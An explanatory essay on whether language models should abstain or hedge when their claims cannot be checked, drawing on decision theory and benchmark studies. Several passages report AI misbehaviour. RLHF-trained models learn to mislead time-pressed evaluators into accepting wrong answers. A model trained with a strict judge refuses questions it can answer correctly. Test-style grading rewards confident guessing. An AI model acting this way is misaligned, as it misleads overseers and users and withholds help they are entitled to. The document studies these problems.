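# Should a language model answer less often or hedge more when its claims cannot be checked?

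## What it means that a claim cannot be checked

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. A reader can check some answers immediately, for example by running a line of code, but has no immediate way to check many others. For these cases, developers can have the model decline to answer when it may be wrong, or answer and state how sure it is. Both policies have drawbacks, which depend partly on who cannot check the answer and why.

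Suppose a doctor needs a dose of the antibiotic cefepime for an eleven-year-old whose kidneys have failed and whose blood is continuously filtered by a machine. There is little evidence on dosing such patients. A chatbot could give a dose, an interval and an infusion time without expressing any doubt. It could give the same numbers and add that they have about a 60% chance of being right. Or it could say that it does not know and refer the doctor to the hospital pharmacist.

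In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) put this question and two like it to six chatbots between July and September 2025 and got replies of all three kinds. Six investigators each entered the three cases, so each chatbot gave 18 replies. ChatGPT never acknowledged uncertainty, while Claude did so in all 18 replies and occasionally declined to recommend a dose. The chatbots agreed with the doses that the investigators had drawn from the medical literature 63% of the time on average, ranging from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians. When an investigator repeated a question to the same chatbot, the highest daily dose was up to eleven times the lowest. The expressions of doubt were also little help in choosing between chatbots, because Claude and Microsoft Copilot agreed with the literature equally often (69%), though Copilot acknowledged uncertainty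 in only one reply.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement by a model. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reserves the word for false statements made confidently. The difference matters when comparing the two policies, because a model that lacks the facts can avoid hallucinating under the first definition only by not answering, while under the second it can also do so by admitting doubt.

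Abstention means giving no answer because the model may be wrong. Deferral is abstention that hands the question to a person (like the pharmacist in the example), a source or another system. A hedge is a phrase or number, attached to an answer, that conveys how likely the answer is to be right. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats abstention as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty. That blurs the choice between hedging and abstaining, so it is better to define them separately.

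To measure how often a model abstains and what it gains by doing so, we can use its answer rate, the share of questions it attempts, and its attempted accuracy, the share of attempted questions it answers correctly. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 48% of questions and answered 22% of all questions correctly, for an attempted accuracy of about 46%. The older o4-mini attempted 99% and answered 24% of all questions correctly, for an attempted accuracy of 24%. While o4-mini's share of correct answers was two percentage points higher, it answered 75% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

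### Who cannot check, and what goes wrong

A claim is uncheckable for a reader, a trainer or everyone if they cannot establish its truth with a reasonable amount of time and effort when it matters. Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it takes years. An answer key makes a hard maths problem trivial to check, so whether a claim is checkable can depend on who is checking it.

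Readers may lack the time, skill or sources to check a claim. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists obstacles in poorer regions, including unreliable connections, expensive mobile data, paywalled journals and a shortage of local reference works. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), lack of expertise appeared to be the usual reason for not checking, though few participants explained why they did not check. Readers could ask an expert but often do not. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 90 of 115 respondents had never discussed AI-generated information with a health professional.

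A reader who cannot check an answer may act on a false one. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism, a form of poisoning, after following the chatbot's advice on cutting salt. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people judge chatbots' medical advice, participants agreed with some of the inaccurate advice and rejected some of it. Signs of care can make a false answer more likely to be believed. In one reply that Hambrick and colleagues examined, Claude correctly calculated how fast a machine would clear a drug from a toddler's blood, then recommended at most half the dose that the literature supports. The equations would have reassured a doctor in a hurry. Distrusting every answer is also harmful, because the reader then rejects correct ones. Researchers use the term "appropriate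 reliance" for accepting a model's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Trainers face a version of the same problem. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which does not label statements as true or false. The model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthdays. Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers or choose between them, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgments. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.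 They use the reward model because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.

When a task has an answer key, a trainer can reward correct answers directly, without raters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes building a model for Indian languages, reports that such rewards work only for tasks with checkable answers and that the model's developers used a reward model for the rest. On those remaining tasks, training rewards whatever looks right to the rater.

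In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how often human evaluators accepted a model's answers with how often those answers were correct. They trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each reply. The researchers already had the correct answers, which other people had worked out without a time limit. When the reward model was trained on general chatbot preferences, RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 9.4 points but barely changed how often the model was right. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of its answers that evaluators accepted rose from 47% to 70%.

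Replacing the human rater with another language model shifts the difficulty to that model. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know", with a judge model deciding which answers earned the reward. At its ordinary setting, one judge accepted 70–80% of the answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer every question. With the same judge at a much stricter setting, one model refused 98% of the questions about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that it had answered correctly before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. Training without an answer key can therefore make a model falsely confident or make it refuse questions it can answer, and either fault affects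 every user of the model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that training on a model's judgments worked about as well as training on correct answers where both were available. Prolonged training on judgments produced answers that the evaluator wrongly rated highly, but mixing in even a few correct answers made training more stable.

In all these experiments, as is common in the field, researchers pick questions whose answers they know and withhold the answers from the reader or the trainer. They cannot do this for claims that nobody can check yet, of which forecasts are the main example. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) notes that a forecast can take weeks or months to resolve, and that a question about what would have happened under a different policy never resolves, because history cannot be rerun. People have to decide before the answer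 arrives. Even afterwards, one outcome cannot show that a forecast of 70% was wrong, so a forecaster can remain overconfident for a long time without anyone being able to prove it.

There are partial substitutes for checking a forecast against its outcome. Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, look for forecasts that contradict each other. A model that gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election has made a mistake, which is clear before the vote. Their consistency scores correlated with later accuracy, though a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be wrong. Lee and colleagues instead asked 24 models about simulated worlds, which they could replay a thousand times to find the true probabilities. In a city simulator, every model overestimated the probability of rare events. The models' average forecasts ranged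 from 5% to 30% for events that occurred in about 1.5% of replays.

Abstaining is an odd way to answer a forecasting question. "I don't know" is true of every open question about the future, so it doesn't help anyone tell a likely event from an unlikely one the way a probability can.

### Calibration and discrimination

A stated probability needs two properties to be useful, calibration and discrimination, and a model can have one without the other. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 60% of the answers it gives at 60% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This is usually measured by AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. You draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is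 the share of such bets you would win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Yona and colleagues give the simplest case in which the two differ, a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The table compares it with two other invented models. Each model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The last column applies a confidence threshold of 70%, meaning that a model should abstain when its probability of being right is below 70%.

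| Model | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC | With a 70% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% on every answer | Yes | 0.5 | Attempts nothing |
| B | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | Yes | 0.81 | Attempts 50, gets 45 right, withholds 15 right answers |
| C | 99% on the 60 right answers, 95% on the 40 wrong ones | No | 1 | Attempts all 100, gets 40 wrong |

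Model A's hedge is honest but doesn't help a reader choose among its answers. Abstention doesn't help either, because any threshold makes the model answer everything or nothing. Model B can trade answers for reliability. With a 70% threshold, it answers half the questions and its accuracy on those it attempts rises from 60% to 90%, but it withholds 15 correct answers. Model C could abstain perfectly with a threshold of, say, 97%, but finding that number would require testing the model on questions with known answers. A reader who took its 95% at face value would be badly misled.

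Another property, which Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty, can be tested without an answer key. The confidence that a model's words convey should match its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is true. If a model gives conflicting answers when someone repeats a question, answering with "certainly" is unfaithful even when the answer is correct.

### Refusing for other reasons

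Models also decline requests that they could fulfil. The survey by Wen and colleagues groups the reasons for abstaining by whether they come from the question (it is ambiguous, or nobody could know the answer), the model's knowledge, or human values such as safety and privacy. Hedging is an alternative to abstaining only when the model lacks knowledge, since adding a confidence score to instructions for building a weapon would not make them safer to give.

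Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety can look the same from the outside. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used matched requests, such as one for the phone number of a person who does not exist and one for that of a real person whose privacy is at stake. It compared a model's internal activity on each request with its activity on a similar request that it should answer. The shifts towards refusal pointed in largely the same direction, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical, but the two kinds were still distinguishable. A classifier trained to spot safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, while one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy.

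This matters for training because changing one kind of refusal can affect the other. When Son and colleagues trained small models to refuse unsafe requests first and questions about facts they didn't know second, general ability and factual accuracy fell substantially, while the reverse order preserved both.

### Replies between answering and declining

Besides withholding or hedging a claim, a model can make it less specific. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. "Sometime in autumn" would have been correct, and even a random guess is right about one time in four for the season, compared with one in 365 for the day. But the season can still be wrong, so the model may need to hedge or withhold it, and someone filling in a form can't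 use it. Similarly, a range of cefepime doses wide enough to be safely correct might not help a doctor choose a dose.

Asking a clarifying question helps when the doubt comes from the request. OpenAI states in its guidelines for model behaviour that asking for clarification, or indicating uncertainty, is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. But the doctor in the cefepime case had already given the child's weight, the filter and the flow rate, and more detail about the patient would not make up for the missing dosing studies.

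Searching can supply a fact that the model lacks, but the model has to decide when to search and how much weight to give a result that conflicts with the answer it would otherwise have given. Yona and colleagues argue that it needs a sense of its own uncertainty to make both decisions. If the sources disagree, or the question is about the future, the model still has to choose between hedging and abstaining.

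A cited source can make an uncheckable claim checkable if the source exists and the reader can obtain it. In the dosing study, Hambrick and colleagues found that one of the six Claude replies that cited sources had made one up. How much a real source helps depends on its form. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Retrieved passages and model-written explanations both made them faster than having only the full document, but the explanations also made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

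## The decision theory of answering, hedging and abstaining

Decision theory ranks policies by expected score, which is the sum of each outcome's score times its probability. To apply it to a language model, someone has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. That depends on the question, because a wrong birthday might spoil a quiz, while a wrong dose of cefepime could harm a child.

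### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose probability of being right is p can expect p − (1 − p) × L from answering. If the penalty L is t/(1 − t), for some t between 0 and 1, the expected score simplifies to

(p − t) / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. So t is the confidence threshold, and anyone who sets a penalty also sets a threshold. A penalty of 1 corresponds to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

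If the threshold is 75% and a model is 60% sure of its answer, its expected score from answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. If a wrong answer lost only 1 point, the expected score would be 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the model should answer.

Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that tests of language models should state this rule in each question. Their preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), gives the correct figure of 3. It also puts the rule in a form that is easier to grasp, with partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. If a blank earns 75% of the marks, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be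 right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) uses a third scale, on which the expected score of answering is p − t. All three scales lead to the same decision, as the table shows for a 75% threshold and a model that is 60% sure.

| Scale | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Expected score of answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
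| p − t | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.15 |

The rule gives a model a reason to abstain but no estimate of how likely it is to be right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, lists three requirements for following a stated threshold: the model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A tester can check part of this without an answer key. Raising the threshold does not make a model's answer more likely to be right, so a model that declines a question at 50% should also decline it at 90%. Moon found small open models that declined at the lower threshold but answered at the higher one.

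### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Because errors carry no penalty, the threshold for answering is zero, so a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives a short proof that guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining when wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero. Suppose a question has a finite number of possible replies and at least one earns the point. Whatever the model believes about the question, some reply must have a chance of being right, and therefore an expected score above zero. For example, a model with no idea of someone's birthday can expect 1/365 of a point by naming a random date. If two models know the same facts, one that always guesses when unsure has a higher expected score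 than one that admits ignorance. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user solve the problem. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a fabricated answer that looks helpful.

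The proof is trivial, as its authors acknowledge. The step from test scores to the behaviour of deployed models is more contestable. It assumes that developers select for guessing because they choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their scores. To show how this could happen, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy for hallucination on four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The remedy lowered GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when the researchers deducted a point for each error. When they stated the scoring in the question, the remedy raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where they told the models to make their best guess.

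A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a technique that reduced errors. The experiment does not show that developers have rejected such techniques for that reason. Developers can resist the pressure to favor accuracy, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it answered slightly fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than o4-mini.

Some human exams have also stated their penalties. The 2025 preprint mentions India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, all of which have penalized wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks. An explicit threshold also makes models easier to compare. Without one, a model that abstains often does better under some penalties, and a model that rarely abstains does better under others. When the question states the threshold, a single model can be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

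Outside exams, people rarely tell a chatbot how much an error would harm them. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and note that OpenAI's guidelines only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking fits any confidence threshold for answering between 0 and 100%. A developer who wants a chatbot to abstain still has to choose a threshold or have the model infer one from the conversation.

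### Chow's reject option

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern recognition system should refuse to classify an input and how its error rate depends on how often it refuses. In the usual statement of Chow's rule, the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct classification and c for a refusal. The system should choose the most probable label if that label's probability is above 1 − c, and otherwise refuse. A 75% threshold corresponds to c = 0.25.

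*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that to decide whether to abstain, a system only needs to know whether its probability of being correct is above a threshold. With a refusal cost of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the system should answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Deciding whether to abstain is therefore easier than stating an accurate probability. The refusal cost can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a chatbot could use a higher threshold for drug doses than for birthdays.

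Sometimes the harm from a wrong answer and the harm from abstaining can't be measured on the same scale. A hospital, for example, might measure a wrong dose by the harm to patients and a missing answer by the minutes of a pharmacist's time it takes up. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, analysed two approaches that don't need a common scale. A developer can cap the error rate among attempted answers and then answer as much as possible, or fix a minimum answer rate and then make as few errors as possible. They proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's. The model answers the cases with the lowest expected loss and declines the rest, with a random choice needed, if at all, only for cases exactly at the cut-off.

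For this, a model only has to rank its answers correctly, so it needs discrimination but not calibration. But as with Model C in the earlier table, the developer needs questions with known answers to place the cut-off. For claims that nobody can check, the developer must assume that a cut-off found on other questions will still work.

### Rewarding an honest probability

A threshold tests only whether a model's confidence is above or below one value. Rewarding the model for the number itself takes what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by stating their true belief. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. They trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, and credit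 atmospheric scientists with developing much of the method. (In that literature "hedging" means stating a probability other than one's true belief, which is almost the reverse of its meaning here.)

The Brier score is a common example. It penalizes a forecaster by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model that is 60% sure does best to say so, because its expected penalty is 0.24 if it states 60%, 0.33 if it states 90% and 0.40 if it claims certainty. Some rules that look reasonable reward overconfidence instead. If a tester scored a model at its stated probability when it was right and at one minus that probability when it was wrong, a statement of 60% would earn 0.6 or 0.4. The same model could then expect a score of 0.52 for stating 60% and 0.60 for claiming certainty.

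Moon notes that a proper scoring rule is a mixture of threshold scores. For example, suppose a model states a probability q and a tester draws a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The tester treats the model as having answered if q is above t and as having abstained if not, then scores the result on the p − t scale. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one loses q²/2. This equals a bonus of half a point for being right, minus half the Brier penalty. A model that states 60% has in effect answered everyone whose threshold is below 60% and abstained for everyone else.

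Without the bonus for being right, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a 0% chance that it was right. Kalai and colleagues make a similar objection to using calibration as a measure of hallucination, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. With the bonus, an honest model's expected score is p²/2, so it scores best by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

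### Why an honest hedge should be at least as good as silence

The case for hedging rests on a theorem about information. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) counts one experiment as more informative than another if, for every possible decision, someone using the first can reach any level of risk they could reach using the second. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* restates this as the condition that every decision maker who updates beliefs by the rules of probability can expect to do at least as well with the more informative signal. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone could reproduce the less informative signal from the more informative one without learning anything more about the truth.

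Hedged answers meet that condition. Given a list of answers with honest probabilities, a reader could cross out every answer below 70% to imitate a model that abstains below that level, or cross out the probabilities to imitate a model that never hedges. A reader given only the output of one of those models could not recover the missing answers or probabilities. So a hedged answer is never worse than silence for a rational reader who understands the probabilities.

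Model B from the same table, with 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 30%, shows how much a reader can gain from this. Suppose a reader gains 1 from acting on a right answer and acts only when the expected gain is positive. The table below gives the total gain for three readers who lose different amounts from acting on a wrong answer.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Every answer, no hedges | Abstains below 70% | Every answer, with its probability |
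| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 50 | 43.75 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The first reader needs only a 20% chance of being right, so abstention withholds answers worth having. The third needs a 75% chance and, without hedges to tell the good answers from the bad, ignores them all. Only hedging gives all three readers the best available result. Abstention works as well as hedging for the second and third readers because it withholds exactly the answers they would have disregarded. If a model abstained below each reader's own threshold, readers would lose nothing, provided their only choice was whether to act. But a developer who sets one threshold for millions of people doesn't know what each of them needs.

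The ordering does not depend on practical stakes. Pruss (2025) compared experiments by how much they improve a person's beliefs, measured by proper scoring rules, and arrived at a mathematical condition from Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). An honest hedge therefore also helps someone who only wants accurate beliefs.

### Two readers and one uncertain answer

The theorem assumes that readers use a hedge correctly. Another invented example shows what happens when some do not. A model is 60% sure of an answer. A reader who acts on it gains 1 if it is right, but if it is wrong, a bold reader loses 1 and a cautious reader loses 3.

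Acting has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 for the bold reader, who should act, and 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 for the cautious reader, who should not. If the model abstains, both get 0. If it hedges and both understand the hedge, the bold reader gets 0.2 and the cautious reader still gets 0, so hedging is better than abstaining. But a cautious reader who ignores the hedge and acts loses 0.6 on average, three times what the bold reader gains. With equal numbers of each, hedging is better than abstaining only if fewer than a third of the cautious readers ignore the hedge.

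This limit depends on the mix of readers. If three-quarters of them were cautious, hedging would lose once more than one in nine of the cautious ones ignored the hedge. If only a quarter were cautious, all of them could ignore it and hedging would still break even. Timid readers also lower the limit. With equal numbers of bold and cautious readers, it would fall from a third to a sixth if the hedge put off half the bold readers and they did nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that it may be better to withhold low-confidence answers from users who disregard warnings. Experiments are needed to find out how many readers do so.

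The example also shows why it matters whether readers can check. Suppose a reader can check the answer before acting, but doing so subtracts k from the reader's gain. A cautious reader who checks will find the answer right 60% of the time and gain 1, and will otherwise discard it, for an expected gain of 0.6 − k. That is better than gaining nothing if k is less than 0.6. The bold reader should also check if k is less than 0.4, and otherwise act without checking.

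If checking reduces the value of an answer by 0.1, the hedged answer is worth 0.5 to each reader who uses it properly. With equal numbers of both kinds of reader, hedging then beats silence unless more than about 90% of the cautious readers ignore the hedge and act without checking. When checking is impossible, that limit falls back to a third. A cautious reader then gains nothing from an answer that is 60% likely to be right, and may be tempted to act on it. An answer that is 80% likely to be right would still be worth 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 to that reader.

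These figures are based on the assumption that a reader who gets no answer does nothing. A reader who would guess instead, or ask a worse chatbot, loses more from getting no answer. Deferral can be worth more than zero, for example if it sends the doctor to a pharmacist who knows the dose. A hedged answer could send the doctor to the same pharmacist, but only if the doctor treats the hedge as a reason to check.

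### When hedges mislead

Miscalibrated hedges can leave a rational reader worse off than no answer would. If a model gives 80% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time, a cautious reader who gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses 3 by acting on a wrong one expects to gain 0.2 but loses 0.6 on average. A reader who knew the model's record could avoid this loss by reading "80%" as 60%. Blackwell's argument that extra information can't hurt a rational reader can therefore still hold when the numbers are inaccurate, as long as readers know how often the answers given each number are right.

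Overconfidence also leads a model to answer when it should abstain. A model that assigns its answer an 80% chance of being correct will answer at a 75% threshold even if the real chance is 60%. Developers can correct both problems by testing the model on questions with known answers, then moving the cut-off or adjusting the stated probabilities. The correction may not carry over to other questions. When Moon tuned a cut-off on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the cut-off did worse at a 75% threshold than telling the models to answer or say "I abstain".

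Uniform hedging fails even when it is accurate. If Model B attached "about 60% likely" to all 100 of its answers, its hedges would help no more than Model A's. The cautious reader would ignore every answer and gain 0, instead of the 30 available from a model that abstained below 70%. The reader who loses 1 from an error would gain 20 instead of 40. Blackwell's ordering does not support hedging here, because nobody can reconstruct the abstaining model's choices from a warning that is the same on every answer. A standard disclaimer under every reply fails for the same reason.

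Finally, readers need feedback to learn how much to trust a hedge. People can judge a weather forecaster because they see each day whether it rained. A reader would have to check roughly 30 answers given at 80% confidence to have a good chance of noticing that such answers are right only 60% of the time. A reader who can't check any will never find out. If the hedge is a word like "probably", the reader also has to guess what probability it stands for. A developer could publish how often the model's answers at each level of confidence have been right, but only for questions whose answers somebody knows.

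## What tests of models show about the cost of abstaining

When a model declines a question, its reader either avoids a wrong answer or loses a right one. Researchers can count how often each happens on questions with known answers if they also find out what the model would have answered. Most benchmarks record only that the model declined, which makes it hard to tell whether it could have answered correctly.

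### What benchmarks count

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made SimpleQA Verified by cutting OpenAI's SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates, fixed or dropped faulty answer keys and favoured questions that three leading models had got wrong. One question asks which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree. The thirteen models tested had to answer from memory, because with search tools they get nearly everything right. Another model marked each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. The table gives results for five of the thirteen, all now superseded, as percentages of all questions unless the heading says otherwise.

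| Model | Attempted | Right | Wrong | Right, of those attempted | F1 | Right minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 55.3 | 43.6 | 55.9 | 55.6 | +11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 54.1 | 28.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 27.8 | 69.1 | 28.7 | 28.2 | −41.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 42.8 | 24.6 | −5.8 |
| o4-mini | 96.5 | 23.0 | 73.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 | −50.5 |

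Haas and colleagues rank models by F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. For a model that attempts a of n questions and gets c right, F1 is 2c/(n + a). Each additional attempt adds 1 to the denominator, and a right answer also adds 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F1, which for Claude Opus 4 means more than 14%. F1 penalizes wrong answers so lightly that Gemini 2.5 Flash gets the same score as Opus 4 despite giving four times as many of them. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones, a score that guessing improves only when the chance of being right is above 50%, puts the two models 44 points apart.

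Opus 4 declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions, yet the answers it gave were no more reliable than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered nearly everything. Opus 4 had probably learned fewer of the facts, and abstaining only brought the accuracy of the answers it gave up to Gemini's level. Neither model was accurate enough for a reader who needs an answer to have a 75% chance of being right.

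The last two rows resemble the comparison of gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini that Kalai and colleagues published in September 2025. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 mini's accuracy was 5.7 points lower than o4-mini's and its error rate was 50 points lower, or about nine fewer errors for each correct answer lost. This ratio does not isolate the effect of abstaining, because the two models were trained differently and may not have learned the same facts.

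The company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark around the subtraction in the table's last column. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, to 36 models without search. They told the models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Their index runs from −100 to 100:

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

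Here c is the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. In November 2025 only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered more questions correctly (39%, against 36% for Claude), but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right. Jackson and colleagues call this figure the hallucination rate.

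Scores are much higher now than they were then. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. If the formula has not changed, it answered about 22% of questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10%. By the same calculation, Claude 4.1 Opus answered 31% wrongly and declined or only partly answered 33%.

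Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced and revised some of the questions in October, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the fall in errors seems to come from greater knowledge rather than caution. Of the questions it did not get right, Fable 5.1 answered about 69% wrongly, compared with 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus. For a reader who gains 1 point from each right answer and loses 3 from each error, Fable 5.1's 68 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions would give a net gain of only 2 points (68 − 66).

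A low hallucination rate proves little by itself. In an earlier 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. It must have declined nearly every question it could not answer, and it could probably answer few. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations 5%. Kalai and colleagues asked for the main scoreboards, and not just specialist tests, to stop rewarding guesses, and this weighting is a small step towards that.

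*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tried to distinguish caution from lack of knowledge by asking models only questions they should be able to answer. It used 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly train on, and counted every refusal as a mistake. By that standard, Llama-3.1-405B wrongly refused 56.77% of the questions. It got 26.84% of the questions it attempted wrong and answered 31.62% of all questions correctly. GPT-4o refused only 4.13%, got 45.15% of the questions it attempted wrong and answered 52.59% of all questions correctly. Some of Llama's refusals were probably justified, because a model does not retain everything it was trained on.

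Per 100 questions, GPT-4o gave 21 more right answers and 32 more wrong answers than Llama. Readers with a confidence threshold below about 40% would have done better with GPT-4o, those with a threshold between 40% and 73% with Llama, and those with a threshold above 73% with neither.

Two Llama models make a fairer comparison because both have 70 billion parameters. Version 3.1 refused 52% of the questions and version 3.3 refused 20%. The newer version gave about 10 more right answers per 100 questions and 22 more wrong ones, so only three in ten of its additional answers were right. If the two versions store roughly the same facts, most of the older one's extra refusals were on questions it would have answered wrongly.

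Refusing works less well for longer answers. When Bang and colleagues asked for a paragraph or more on better-known topics, Llama-3.1-405B refused only 9% of requests, and Wikipedia supported 57% of the claims in its answers. To avoid those errors, the model would have had to leave out or hedge individual claims.

### The price of fewer errors

Models differ in how much they know as well as how often they abstain, so comparisons between them don't isolate the effect of abstaining. Yona and colleagues instead simulated a single model to estimate what it loses when it abstains more often. The model gets 25% of questions wrong, and its confidence is well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71. It withholds its least confident answers first, and the cut-off rises until the error rate falls to 5%.

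Out of 100 questions, the model answers 75 correctly and 25 incorrectly. Withholding enough answers to remove 20 of the errors also removes 39 of the right answers, or 52%. The reader is left with 36 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 59 blanks. With an AUROC of 0.85, removing the same number of errors would remove about 28% of the right answers. The loss falls below 5% only when AUROC is at least 0.95.

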